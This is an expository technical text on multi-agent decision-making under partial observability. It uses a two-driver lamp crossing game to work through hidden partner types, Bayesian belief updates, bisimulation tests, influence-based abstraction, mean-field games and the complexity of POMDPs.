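So far the driver has known the partner's rule. Now suppose the partner's type is hidden from the driver. It is drawn at random before the first meeting, and the partner is equally likely to be a lamp reader or an always-waiter.

Game theorists distinguish this from ordinary randomising. A behavioural policy randomises afresh at each step, whereas a mixed policy picks one policy at random before play and keeps it. A tempting shortcut is to replace a mixed policy by its average, which is a behavioural policy. At A, half the pool goes, so the averaged partner goes with probability 1/2. At B, neither type goes, so the averaged partner always waits. This averaged partner has a stationary policy and induces an MDP:

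V(A) = 0.9 (0.5 V(B) + 0.5 V(A))

V(B) = 1 + 0.9 V(A)

The solution is V(A) ≈ 3.103 and V(B) ≈ 3.793, an average of 3.45 over the two starting colours. The optimal policy is to wait at A and go at B, but against the real pool it earns much less than the model predicts. The table gives the average over the starting colours for each deterministic lamp-only policy.

| Driver's policy | Against the lamp reader | Against the always-waiter | Against the pool | Against the averaged partner |
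|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at A, go at B | 5 | 0.5 | 2.75 | 3.45 |
| Always wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go at A, wait at B | −2 | 0.5 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Always go | −15 | 10 | −2.5 | −2.5 |

The last two columns differ only in the first row. If the driver waits at A, the partner's type decides whether the lamp changes. A partner who always waits leaves it at A, and both drivers wait forever. The averaged partner goes half the time, so the lamp soon changes. In the other rows, either the type has no effect on the lamp or the driver earns nothing anyway. Averaging gives the right expected payoff for the first meeting, but it is wrong once the type also affects which states come later.

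This explains two of Zhu and Lin's theorems. A repeated game has only one state, so an opponent's type cannot affect which state comes next, and a player earns the same against a mixture of memoryless opponents as against their average. In a game with several states, the two values can differ. Zhu and Lin show this by writing down the equation each value satisfies and noting that the equations are different. The first row of the table gives a numerical example.

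The proof of the result for repeated games assumes that the player's own policy is memoryless. If the player can remember, replacing the pool of partners with its average can give the wrong best response, even with a single state. Suppose there is no lamp and the partner either always goes or always waits, with equal probability. The averaged partner tosses a coin at each meeting, and the best response is to wait forever, which earns 0. Against the real pool, a driver can wait once, see what the partner does, and then go forever if the partner waited, which earns 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5.

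The same idea works with the lamp. The driver keeps a belief about the type, and after seeing the others take a₋ᵢ in state s, Bayes' rule updates it:

b′(k) ∝ b(k) πₖ(a₋ᵢ | s)

Here πₖ is the policy of type k. If the driver cannot see the partner's move, the chance of the observed next state under type k takes the place of πₖ(a₋ᵢ | s). At B both types wait, so a meeting there teaches the driver nothing, but it is safe to go. At A, the driver waits and watches the lamp. If it flips, the partner is the lamp reader and the rest of play is worth 5.263 from B. If it stays, the partner always waits and the driver can go at every meeting, for 10. The values before the driver knows the type are therefore

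V(A) = 0.9 (0.5 × 5.263 + 0.5 × 10) ≈ 6.868

V(B) = 1 + 0.9 × 6.868 ≈ 7.182

The average is 7.03, compared with 2.75 for the best of the four lamp-only policies. A driver who knew the type from the start would average (5 + 10)/2 = 7.5, so having to learn the type lowers the average by less than half a point.

Playing the best response to the most likely type can also be a mistake. Suppose the always-waiter has probability 0.6. The best response to an always-waiter is to go, but going at A earns 0.6 − 4 × 0.4 = −1 on average, while waiting for one meeting reveals the type at no loss. The driver should go at A only when the probability of an always-waiter exceeds 0.8, where the gain from going outweighs the risk of a collision.

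Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games*, tested this shortcut in a simulated chase, where two pursuers with limited views hunt an evader whose type they don't know. They trained one pursuit policy against each of nine evader types, and a selector could switch between the nine policies at every step. Some selectors guessed the evader's type and used the matching policy. Another learned from reward alone which policy to use, and it received 11.2% more reward than the best guessing selector, even though it often chose a policy that did not match the evader's true type.

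Guessing the type more accurately would not have closed the whole gap. When the researchers revealed the true type late in the chase and switched to the matching policy, the result was still worse than with the reward-trained selector. Each policy had learned to chase from the start of an episode, and a late switch put it in positions that were rare in its training.

### How hard the hidden-type problem is

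In the lamp game, one meeting at A reveals the type, because the two types never act alike there. If instead one type goes at A nine times in ten and the other three times in ten, each Go at A multiplies the odds in favour of the first type by 3, and each Wait divides them by 7. The belief then depends on how many times each action has occurred at A over the whole match, which no window of fixed length records. Zhu and Lin conclude that the best response to a mixture of constant-memory policies need not be a constant-memory policy.

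They then relate the problem to known ones through two constructions. The first turns the search for a best response into a POMDP whose state consists of the window, the global state and the opponents' type. The player observes everything except the type, which stays fixed throughout an episode. Such a problem is a contextual MDP, in which one of several MDPs is drawn at random at the start of each episode and the player is not told which.

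Conversely, the second construction turns any contextual MDP into a game against a mixture of memoryless opponents. In its simplest form, the opponent has one action for each context, and an opponent of type c always plays action c, so the player faces the MDP for context c. The player must see the states but not the opponent's actions, because the first action would reveal the context. Under that condition, finding a best response to a mixture is as hard as solving contextual MDPs.

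The results so far are proved, but the conclusion that the best response may be impossible to compute rests partly on a conjecture. Solving infinite-horizon POMDPs optimally is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can do it for every case. Contextual MDPs are a special kind of POMDP and could be easier, though Zhu and Lin say it is commonly conjectured that they are not significantly easier. Some cases are also much harder than others. The belief needs only one number per type, however many global states there are, and Zhu and Lin note that algorithms that exploit the visible part of the state run significantly faster in practice than general POMDP methods.

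### Partners who change type during play

A partner might also change type between meetings. Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi (2024), in *Anticipating Oblivious Opponents in Stochastic Games*, study opponents who follow one of n known policies and switch between them by chance. After each step, an opponent with policy j moves to policy j′ with probability Mⱼⱼ′, whatever the player does, which is why they call the opponent oblivious. The player sees the global state and the opponent's past actions but never the current policy. Treating the policy's index as part of the state gives

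P(s′, j′ | s, j, a) = Mⱼⱼ′ Σ πⱼ(a₂ | s) T(s′ | s, a, a₂)

with the sum over the opponent's actions a₂. To update the belief, the player applies Bayes' rule to the action just seen and then applies the switching probabilities.

The hidden type and the averaged partner are both special cases of this model. If the opponent never switches policies, its type is fixed for the whole match. If its next policy doesn't depend on its current one, past actions don't help predict the next policy, and the averaged model is exact. In a version of the lamp game, the partner switches between lamp reader and always-waiter with probability ε after every meeting, and the driver sees the partner's moves. With both types equally likely at first, the best achievable value, averaged over the starting colours, is 7.03 at ε = 0, 5.14 at ε = 0.1 and 3.45 at ε = 0.5. At ε = 0.1 the best response always goes at B, and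 goes at A only if the partner waited the last time the lamp showed A. Only five different beliefs ever occur under this policy.

Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues look for such small sets of beliefs automatically. Their algorithm builds a finite machine that reads the states and the opponent's actions, and it attaches a belief to each node. It guarantees that the attached belief differs from the exact one by at most λ, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. Combining the machine with the game gives a finite MDP, and the error in its optimal value is at most proportional to λ.

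The construction is certain to succeed if every switching probability is large enough. Frequent switching makes old evidence lose relevance, so an error in the belief shrinks over time. In a rock-paper-scissors test with four opponent policies and λ = 0.1, the machine needed 6 nodes when the opponent changed policy with probability 0.5 at each step, 20 nodes at 0.4 and 80 at 0.3. At 0.2 the algorithm failed. As switching becomes rarer, the problem approaches the case where the type is drawn once and old evidence stays relevant.

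The researchers also applied the method to recordings of people assembling furniture and surgeons performing cataract operations, to predict the next action or tool. They built the list of policies from three-quarters of the recordings and tested on the rest. For the operations, with 41 possible tools, the machine assigned an average probability of 0.51 to 0.53 to the tool used next. That probability barely changed even though the machine's size ranged from 207 to 2,404 nodes depending on the settings.

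All of this assumes that the player's list of the partner's possible policies is complete. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues prove that a moderate error in the switching probabilities only loosens the guarantee on the belief, but a missing policy can leave the player with no belief to act on. If the driver has allowed only for a lamp reader and an always-waiter, and the partner goes at B, which neither type ever does, every term in Bayes' rule is zero and the update is undefined.

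## Deciding whether the player's observation is enough

Against a partner who always waits, a driver who cannot see the lamp does as well as one who can, because going earns 1 at every meeting under either colour, for a total of 10. Against the lamp reader, going is best at B and waiting is best at A, so a driver who cannot see the lamp makes the wrong first move under one of the two colours. The payoffs do not depend on the lamp in either case, and only the partner differs. A test of whether an observation is enough must therefore examine the induced MDP, which includes the partner's behaviour, as well as the rules of the game.

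### An exact test

Let φ(s) be what the player sees when the global state is s. Suppose for now that there is no noise, so φ simply sorts the global states into classes of look-alikes. Write Tᵢ(C | s, aᵢ) for the probability that the next state lies in class C. The compression φ passes the test if, for any two states s₁ and s₂ in the same class, every action aᵢ and every class C,

rᵢ(s₁, aᵢ) = rᵢ(s₂, aᵢ)

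Tᵢ(C | s₁, aᵢ) = Tᵢ(C | s₂, aᵢ)

For each action, states that look the same to the player must have the same expected reward and the same probability of leading to each class of look-alike states. The probabilities of reaching individual states within a class may differ.

If φ passes the test, the player's past observations don't matter. They may make some states in the current class more likely than others, but all of those states give the same probabilities for the next class and the same expected reward. So the classes are the states of a smaller MDP.

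The smaller MDP also has the same optimal value as the induced MDP. We can solve the induced MDP's Bellman equation by repeated substitution, starting from a guess of 0 everywhere. The first guess is equal across look-alike states, and each later guess is too, because under any given action look-alike states have the same reward and the same probability of reaching each class. The limit V therefore has one value per class, and look-alike states have the same best actions. No player can earn more than V, however much they observe, so a player who sees only the class does as well as one who sees everything.

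*Methods for Computing State Similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Castro and colleagues, 2012) defines bisimulation as the largest equivalence relation on states that meets these two conditions. For Markov chains, which have no actions, the equivalent is lumpability. *A Lumpability-Driven Taxonomy of Strong and Weak Stochastic Bisimilarities* (2026) compares ordinary lumpability, which constrains the rates out of each state in a class, with exact lumpability, which constrains the rates into each state. The test here matches the ordinary kind. A single class containing every state always satisfies the ordinary condition, because the process can never leave it. So when a driver drops the lamp entirely, the second condition holds and only the rewards need checking.

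Suppose a partner goes with probability p at A and q at B. Going then earns the driver an average of 1 − 5p at A and 1 − 5q at B, while waiting earns 0. According to the test, the driver can ignore the lamp exactly when p = q.

| Partner | Payoff for going at A | Payoff for going at B | Passes the test | Best action at A, at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always waits | 1 | 1 | yes | Go, Go |
| Goes one time in five at either colour | 0 | 0 | yes | any |
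| Goes one time in four at A, never at B | −0.25 | 1 | no | Go, Go |
| Lamp reader | −4 | 1 | no | Wait, Go |

The third partner fails the test, yet the driver does not need to see the lamp. Going at A loses a quarter of a point on average, but it is certain to turn the lamp to B, where the driver can go safely. Going at A is worth 3.421, against 3.227 for waiting in the hope that the partner turns the lamp. The best response is therefore to go every time, which even a blind driver can do. Passing the test is sufficient but not necessary for a compression to lose no value. A compression loses value when two states that call for different actions produce the same observation, which is called aliasing. The colours are aliased for a blind driver facing the lamp reader, but not for one facing the third partner.

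Some conditions are weaker than the full test but stronger than this agreement on actions. In an example from *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014), four raw observations violate bisimulation but still merge into two states without loss, because merged observations agree on the value of every action. Checking that condition requires knowing the values, so the player must already have solved the problem, whereas the bisimulation test needs only the rewards and transition probabilities of the induced MDP.

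Ferns and colleagues point out that, in practice, a small change in one probability can destroy an exact equivalence. If the partner who always waited instead goes once in a thousand meetings at A, the two colours stop being equivalent. Ferns and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no answer with a distance between states. The next section covers how much a player can lose when two states are only nearly equivalent.

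### Finding the coarsest compression

The observation is enough if it tells the player which class the state is in under some compression that passes the test, even if the observation itself fails the test. An example is the driver whose dirty windscreen shows the right colour 85% of the time, with the latest reading treated as part of the global state. Against the always-waiting partner, sorting states by reading fails, because a reading of A leaves the true colour uncertain and the true colour changes the odds of the next reading. Putting all the states in one class passes, and any observation is enough to identify that class.

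So the player should look for the coarsest compression that passes, then check whether the observation reveals its classes. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) gives an algorithm for finding this compression, adapted from methods for minimising automata. It starts from a rough partition and splits classes until the states within each class behave alike.

The partner who waits until the driver has gone twice, then goes at every meeting, shows why the splitting is necessary. There are six global states, each made up of the lamp's colour and the number of times the driver has gone, capped at two. Splitting by payoff gives two classes, since going earns 1 at counts 0 and 1 and −4 at count 2. But going at count 0 leads to count 1, in the same class, while going at count 1 leads to count 2, in the other class, so the algorithm separates counts 0 and 1. It then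 stops with three classes, one per count, each containing both colours, so the driver needs to know the count but not the colour.

A more permissive kind of reduction also renames actions. *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard version, an MDP homomorphism, which maps each state to an abstract state and each action to an abstract action. The action mapping may differ from state to state. An optimal policy of the abstract MDP translates back into an optimal policy of the original. This can greatly reduce computation, but it doesn't help a player who observes too little. If a lamp shows which of two lanes is clear, the left at A and the right at B, then renaming the actions "clear lane" and "blocked lane" makes the two colours equivalent. The driver still has to see the lamp to know which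 lane is the clear one.

### When the others use no more than the player sees

To run the test, player i needs the induced MDP, and computing it requires the other players' exact probabilities. In one common case, the player can skip this calculation, because the induced MDP passes the test whenever two conditions hold. First, for any two look-alike states and any joint action, player i's reward is the same and so is the probability of reaching each class. Second, every other player's policy depends only on the compressed state.

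Suppose states s₁ and s₂ look alike to player i. The induced reward at s₁ is the average of the game's rewards Rᵢ(s₁, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ), weighted by π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s₁). Replacing s₁ with s₂ changes neither the weights nor the rewards, because the others' policies and the game's rules don't distinguish the two states. The probability of reaching a class C is the average of T(C | s₁, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) with the same weights, so it is also unchanged. The proof doesn't use the others' rewards, so they may depend on the full state.

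In the lamp game, the rules respect the compression that drops the lamp, so the driver can ignore the lamp whenever the partner does. The lamp reader breaks the second condition. The two conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because several players' reactions can cancel out. In the crossing with a third car, going earns the first driver 1 if both others wait and −4 if either goes. Suppose one of the others goes only at A and the other only at B. Both react to the lamp, but exactly one of them goes at every meeting, so going earns the first driver −4 under either colour and the first driver can ignore the lamp.

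In economics, Maskin and Tirole (2001) build an equilibrium concept on the same idea in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium I. Observable Actions*. They consider games in which all players see the whole history, and ask which parts of it a player's strategy should use. They call a sorting of histories into classes consistent if, whenever the other players' strategies depend only on the classes, each player has the same preferences over future plans after any two histories in a class. The payoffs after the two histories need not be equal, since one set may be a rescaled and shifted copy of the other. A Markov strategy, in their sense, depends only on the history's class in the coarsest consistent sorting.

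Different players may need different classes. In one of Maskin and Tirole's examples, one player chooses among three openings, and two others then move simultaneously. One of the two faces the same problem after the first and second openings, while the other faces the same problem after the second and third. They prove that this cannot happen if every two players who move simultaneously can affect each other's problem.

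This definition leaves the lamp out of the lamp game, because neither the payoffs nor the available moves depend on it. But the equilibrium in which one driver goes at A and the other at B does depend on it. Maskin and Tirole call this kind of behaviour bootstrapping: each player conditions on a variable only because the others do. They exclude it from their concept for simplicity, not because they find it uninteresting. Removing the lamp also removes the drivers' way of taking turns, which gives each of them 5 on average, while the equilibrium in which each goes with probability 1/5 gives them 0.

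### Replacing the rest of the game with its influence

When the test fails, the player may still be able to leave part of the global state out of the model if it can predict how that part will behave from its own record. Suppose a driver cannot see the lamp but can see the moves of a partner who reads it. The driver can work out the current colour from the last meeting. If the partner went, the lamp was at A and has flipped to B. If the partner waited and the driver went, the lamp has flipped from B to A. If both waited, it is still at B. After one meeting, the driver can therefore plan with two states, "the partner will go" and "the partner will wait", and leave the lamp out.

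*A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling, 2019) turns this into a general method called influence-based abstraction. It applies to partially observable stochastic games whose global state is a list of variables, with a diagram showing which variables and actions directly affect which others. The other players can follow any fixed policies, including ones that depend on everything those players have seen and done, so a learning algorithm such as Q-learning counts as a fixed policy.

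The running example is House Search, in which two robots look for an object, such as a remote control, in a house with several rooms. At each step, each robot stays in place or tries to move to an adjoining room. Moving uses energy and can fail. A robot in or near the target's room detects the target with some probability, and both robots then see a "found" flag. We take the second robot's point of view and hold the first robot's policy fixed.

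The method begins by choosing the local variables, which the second robot will model. These must include every variable that directly affects its observations or rewards: its own location, the target's location and the found flag. The robot can model a variable it does not see, such as the target's location. The first robot's location is not included in the model.

The next step is to identify the arrows in the diagram that run from something outside the local model to something inside it, since these show where the rest of the game affects the local model. House Search has one, from the first robot's location at one step to whether the flag is on at the next. Oliehoek and colleagues call the outside end of such an arrow the influence source and the inside end the destination. A source can also be another player's action.

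The third step is to find D, the part of the second robot's local history that it must remember to predict the source. Once D is known, the rest of that history must add nothing to the prediction. Oliehoek and colleagues find D using d-separation, a rule for reading from a diagram which variables become independent once others are known. In House Search, D consists of the past values of the flag, of the target's location and of the second robot's own location. The first two matter because they give evidence of where the first robot has been. If the target has been in the kitchen for five steps and the flag is still off, the first robot has probably not spent much time there.

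With the record chosen, the others' policies yield the influence I(u | D), the probability that the source takes the value u given the record. It has to be worked out for every time step. For a destination with current local variables x and next value x̃′, the local transition probability is then

Pr(x̃′ | x, D, aᵢ) = Σᵤ Pr(x̃′ | x, aᵢ, u) I(u | D)

The first factor is the probability that the flag turns on given both robots' positions, which the rules of the game determine. The second factor supplies the missing information about the first robot. If several destinations share a source, the sum must use their joint probability, because the shared source correlates them.

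The result is an ordinary POMDP, the influence-augmented local model, whose hidden state is the pair (x, D). The theorem is that its optimal value equals that of the full problem, whose hidden state contains the whole global state and the other robot's entire history. After any history the second robot could have, the full model predicts the next local variables by averaging over the first robot's location, with weights that could depend on everything in the local history. D is chosen so that these weights equal I(u | D), so both models give the same probabilities for the next local variables. Those variables determine the second robot's observations and rewards. Working back from the last step, every action therefore has the same value in both models.

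"No loss" means that the reduced model gives the same value as the full model for a player with the same observations. A driver who sees the partner's moves but not the lamp should wait at the first meeting, for a total worth 4.737 in both the full model and the two-state model. A driver who sees the lamp from the start averages 5.

### When the smaller model is smaller

The record D can grow large. For a house with L rooms, Oliehoek and colleagues count the hidden states of each model at step t, first in general and then assuming that the target stays still, the flag never turns off once it is on, and each robot has a known start and four moves that never fail. The last assumption limits each robot to at most 4ᵗ possible paths by step t.

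| Model for the second robot | Hidden states at step t | With 10 rooms, at step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 2³ᵗ⁺¹ Lᵗ⁺³ | 82 billion |
| Local model | 2ᵗ⁺¹ L²ᵗ⁺² | 320 billion |
| Full model, simplified | 2L³ (t + 2) 4ᵗ | 3,072,000 |
| Local model, simplified | L (t + 2) 4ᵗ | 15,360 |

With the simplifications, the "smaller" model is 2L² times smaller than the other model. Without them, it is larger from the third step on in a ten-room house, because storing two location histories takes more space than tracking the first robot.

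The diagram shows only which variables affect which, and the actual probabilities sometimes allow a shorter record. If the two robots detect the target independently, a search that has found nothing gives the same evidence about the first robot wherever the second one looked, so D doesn't need the second robot's past locations. Once the flag is on, the first robot no longer matters. If the target stays still, the current flag, the target's location and the second robot's location are enough, which gives 2L² states, or 200 for ten rooms.

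A second example, about planetary exploration, suits the method better. A rover drives towards a goal, and a satellite with limited battery power can compute a route and send it. The satellite affects the rover only by sending or not sending the plan, so the rover's record is just the time the plan arrived. With 10 locations, 5 battery levels and 5 possible observations for the satellite, the full model would have a million hidden states at step 4 and the local model would have 60.

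Computing the influence still requires tracking everything the satellite might have seen and done, which comes to 50,000 cases at step 4 with the same numbers. But the number of cases is no longer multiplied by the number of rover locations, and the rover can reuse the result if its terrain or goal changes. If the satellite follows a finite-state controller, like those in the previous section, we can track its current node instead of its history, which avoids the exponential growth.

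The construction also shows more precisely how the test's answer depends on the others' policies. The rover faces the same problem with two very different satellite programs if, at every step and for every record, both send the plan with the same probability. The rover's best response depends on the satellite only through I. Algorithms for teams exploit this by searching over influences, which can be far fewer than policies.

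### Very large populations

In some games, a player can leave the other players out of its state and keep no memory of them. The usual setting has N similar players, each with its own state. A player's rewards and transitions depend on the others only through the fractions of players in each state taking each action. For example, a driver choosing a road cares how many cars are on it, not which ones. For finite N, the induced MDP's state still includes every player's state, so a hundred people who are each healthy or infected give about 10³⁰ global states.

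One player can change the fractions by at most 1/N, and if the players act independently, chance fluctuations in the fractions shrink like 1/√N as N grows. When each of 100 drivers takes the bridge with probability one half, the share on the bridge typically differs from one half by about 5 percentage points. With 10,000 drivers, it typically differs by about half a point. A mean-field game takes the limit as N goes to infinity, where the population becomes a deterministic flow ν₀, ν₁, ν₂, … that gives the distribution over states and actions at each time.

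Against a fixed flow, a single player has transition probabilities Pₜ(s′ | s, a, νₜ) and rewards rₜ(s, a, νₜ), where s is now the player's own state. Since νₜ is a known function of time, this is an MDP in own state and time, and the player does not need to observe anyone else. Makkar, Unger and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations*, note that the flow stays fixed when a single player changes policy, because one player among infinitely many has zero weight in the population. In the terms of the previous method, the influence source is the population's distribution, and the record that predicts it is the current time.

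An epidemic model in Guo and Laurière (2026), in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, shows what the reduced problem looks like. Each person is healthy or infected, and at each step either socialises or keeps a distance, which costs w. A healthy person who socialises catches the infection with probability kμₜ, where μₜ is the infected share of the population, and one who keeps a distance cannot catch it. Being infected costs 1 per step, and recovery comes with a fixed probability. The person's MDP has two states and a clock, and the Bellman equation reduces the healthy person's choice to one comparison. Keeping a distance at time t is worthwhile when

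kμₜ (Vₜ₊₁(healthy) − Vₜ₊₁(infected)) > w

The left side depends on today's infected share and, through V, on all later shares. Staying healthy today is worth less if the person is likely to catch the infection next week anyway. Two epidemics with the same share infected today can therefore require different behaviour. Makkar and colleagues prove more generally that the current state of the population does not determine the value of an action, because two population policies can agree now and diverge later. The clock works as a state only because the whole future flow is fixed.

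The player may also need far less than the full distribution. Makkar and colleagues use a routing game with 25 origin-destination pairs and 16 routes for each, so the population's distribution has 400 entries. Travel times depend only on the traffic on each of the 56 road segments, so 56 numbers per step are enough to define the player's problem.

For a finite population, the reduction is an approximation. Guo and Laurière prove that if a policy is a best response to the flow it generates when everyone uses it, then for any ε > 0, nobody in a large enough population can gain more than ε by switching to another policy based on time and their own state. The theorem requires that rewards vary continuously with the population's distribution and that transitions not depend on it, which rules out the epidemic. Guo and Laurière cite similar theorems by other researchers for games in which players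 interact only through the distribution of states. Guo and Laurière's theorem also doesn't cover a player who deviates by watching the others, and in a finite population such a player could gain from the fluctuations.

The reduction needs a flow without randomness, but a shock that affects every player at once, called common noise, makes the flow random however large the population is. If 10,000 drivers all decide by the same weather forecast, the bridge is full or empty depending on the forecast, and adding more drivers doesn't average out that randomness. In the model of *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* (2026), both the population's distribution and that of a single deviating player become random sequences.

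The player can average over a common shock such as a forecast if it is new each day, the player acts before hearing it, and yesterday's traffic has no effect on today's. The driver did this with the private radio signal that two other cars shared. If a shock has lasting effects, the player's own state and the time may not be enough to predict the next state. Suppose that in the epidemic a cold spell either struck last week or did not, with equal odds, and that the infected share is 40% if it did and 10% if it did not, both today and tomorrow. With k = 0.5, socialising carries a risk of 20% or 5%. Someone who stayed at home today and goes out tomorrow faces a risk of 12.5%. Someone who went out today and stayed healthy has mild evidence that there was no cold spell, and faces a risk of 11.9% if they go out again tomorrow. Both people are healthy at the same time, but their chances of infection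 tomorrow differ because of what they did today.

Adding the missing information to the state makes the player's problem an MDP again. In *Recurrent Structural Policy Gradient for Partially Observable Mean Field Games* (2026), the shock follows its own Markov chain, and the current distribution and shock together determine the next distribution. A player who sees both, along with their own state, therefore faces an MDP when the population's policy is fixed. This MDP is much larger, because a distribution over states is a list of continuous numbers. *Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games with Common Noise* (2025) trains neural networks on this larger problem, with policies that take the population's distribution as an input and also depend on the shock. A player who sees only their own state still faces a POMDP, and has to infer what has happened to everyone else from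 what happens to them.

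## Working out what an incomplete observation costs

A driver who cannot see the lamp can still learn its colour by waiting once. Against the lamp reader, a lamp at A flips to B because the partner goes, and a lamp at B stays there because both drivers wait, so the next meeting takes place at B either way. How much reward a player loses by missing an observation therefore depends on what the player remembers as well as sees.

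### Three optimal values

Hold the other players' policies fixed, and let the global state include any of their memory that affects play. Compare the most that player i can earn by choosing actions from the state, from the whole history of observations and own actions, and from the latest observation alone:

V(state) ≥ V(history) ≥ V(memoryless)

The first inequality holds because the optimal value of the induced MDP is an upper bound on the value of every policy, however little the player sees. The second holds because a player with a memory can ignore it. If the observation identifies the classes of a compression that passes the exact test, all three values are equal. Otherwise, the gap between the first two is what the player loses by not seeing the state, and the gap between the last two is what it loses by not remembering.

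### The lamp game with the lamp hidden

Suppose the partner is the lamp reader, the first colour is A or B with equal probability, and the driver sees nothing. If the driver could see the lamp, the driver would wait at A and go at B, which is worth 5 on average.

A blind driver with memory should wait once and then alternate between going and waiting. The first wait earns nothing and brings the lamp to B, where play is worth 5.263, so the total is 0.9 × 5.263 ≈ 4.737. Going first would earn 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1.5 on average, and the total would be −1.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 3 even if the driver could see the lamp from then on.

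A blind driver without a memory has two deterministic policies. Always waiting earns 0 and always going earns −15. But the driver can also go with some probability p at every meeting. Write J(A) and J(B) for the value of this policy from each colour:

J(A) = −4p + 0.9 J(B)

J(B) = p + 0.9 [ p J(A) + (1 − p) J(B) ]

Substituting the first equation into the second gives J(B) = p(1 − 3.6p) / (0.1 + 0.09p). The average over the two starting colours is then

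J(p) = −2p + 0.95p(1 − 3.6p) / (0.1 + 0.09p)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.324p² + 0.72p = 0.075, so p ≈ 0.0997 and J ≈ 0.358. Going more than about 21% of the time is worse than never going.

The table adds a driver whose dirty windscreen shows the right colour 85% of the time, with a fresh reading at every meeting.

| What the driver can use | Best policy | Average value |
|---|---|---|
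| The lamp's colour | Wait at A, go at B | 5.00 |
| Memory, with or without the dirty windscreen | Wait once, then alternate | 4.74 |
| One windscreen reading, may randomise | After reading B, go with probability 0.67 | 2.08 |
| One windscreen reading, no randomising | Go after reading B | 1.80 |
| Nothing, may randomise | Go with probability 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Nothing, no randomising | Always wait | 0 |

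Aliasing causes the blind driver's loss. Remembering one move recovers all but 0.26 of it, because the driver's own moves carry the missing information. The windscreen adds nothing for a driver with a memory. After a reading of B at the first meeting, going is worth at most 4.58, less than the 4.74 from waiting, and later the driver already knows the colour. For a driver without a memory, the same reading is worth up to 1.72.

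Randomising cannot help a player who sees the state. It can help in the hidden game, where the driver goes with the same probability p at both colours, and p also affects how often each colour comes up. At p = 0.1 the lamp shows A at only one meeting in eleven over the long run, so most of the driver's occasional Gos are safe. To get this benefit, the driver has to randomise again at every meeting. A single coin toss before play, to decide between always going and always waiting, would earn only an average of those two policies' payoffs, −15 and 0. A driver with a memory does not need to randomise, because the POMDP is an MDP over beliefs, and some deterministic policy is optimal in that MDP.

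### What memoryless policies give up

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, showed that the gaps in the ranking can be very large. Their example has two states that look the same. In each state, one action gives a reward of R and moves the player to the other state, and the other action gives a reward of −R and leaves the state unchanged. The action that earns R differs between the two states.

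With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, a player who sees the state earns a discounted total of 10. A memoryless player who always takes the same action earns 1 at best on the first step and loses 1 at every later step, for a total of −8. Tossing a fair coin at each step earns 0 on average. Alternating between the actions, which needs a memory, earns at least −1 + 9 = 8. The best repeated action therefore loses 18 of the 20 points between the best and worst possible totals. In general the share lost is γ, so it approaches 1 as γ does. Singh and colleagues conclude that confusing just two states can reduce the total by an arbitrarily large amount, since R can be arbitrarily large, but raising R only changes the units, so the share lost is more informative.

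With hidden states, "the best memoryless policy" may also be undefined until we fix a starting distribution. In an MDP, one policy is best from every state, but Singh and colleagues construct a POMDP in which no memoryless policy maximises the value of every state at once. The hidden lamp has the same property. The blind driver should go with probability 0.067 if play always starts at A, and with probability 0.131 if it always starts at B.

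They therefore recommend maximising the average payoff per step, which does not depend on where play starts as long as every policy eventually visits all the states. The blind driver then does best by going with probability 0.118, which earns an average of 0.056 per meeting, compared with 0.5 for a driver who remembers.

Ordinary learning algorithms do not find these policies. Singh and colleagues prove that Q-learning still converges when it treats observations as states, if the player explores with a fixed random policy. But the values it converges to depend on that policy, because the policy determines how often the player is in each hidden state when it sees a given observation.

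A blind driver who explores by going with probability p meets the lamp at A a fraction p/(1 + p) of the time, so going appears to earn (1 − 4p)/(1 + p) per meeting. With p = 0.1 that is 0.545, and Q-learning assigns a value of 5.45 to going and 4.91 to waiting, so the driver learns to go every time, which is worth −15. With p = 0.5, going appears to lose 0.667, and the driver learns to always wait. Neither policy is close to the 0.36 policy, and nothing in the learner's table shows how bad the first one is.

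In 1994 Littman proved that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for it unless P = NP. *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites this result but adds that memoryless policies perform fairly well in many partially observable problems. It also cites experiments in which Sarsa(λ), a learning algorithm that can credit a reward to actions taken well before it, often found good memoryless policies.

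### How much harder the problem becomes

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that MDPs can be solved in polynomial time, but that finding an optimal policy for a finite number of steps becomes PSPACE-complete when the player sees the state only partially. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time. With no observations, the problem is NP-complete. That case is easier because the player chooses a single sequence of actions, rather than an action for every possible sequence of observations.

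Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also argue that a player most likely cannot act optimally using only polynomial time and memory at each step, even after unlimited computation beforehand. Finding the best policy among those with a short description is somewhat less complex. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* places this problem in a class between NP and PSPACE, but even computing the expected reward of a given small policy is hard.

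If play never ends, finding an optimal policy is undecidable, with or without a discount. A discount makes approximation possible in principle, because distant steps add little to the total. In the lamp game no payoff exceeds 4 in absolute value, so everything after the first 79 meetings changes the total by less than 0.01. The player can then search a finite tree of histories, but with two actions and two possible readings per meeting, that tree has about 4 × 10⁴⁷ branches. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for several variants of the problem, polynomial-time algorithms with a guaranteed distance from the optimum either do not exist or would imply that complexity classes widely thought to be different are the same.

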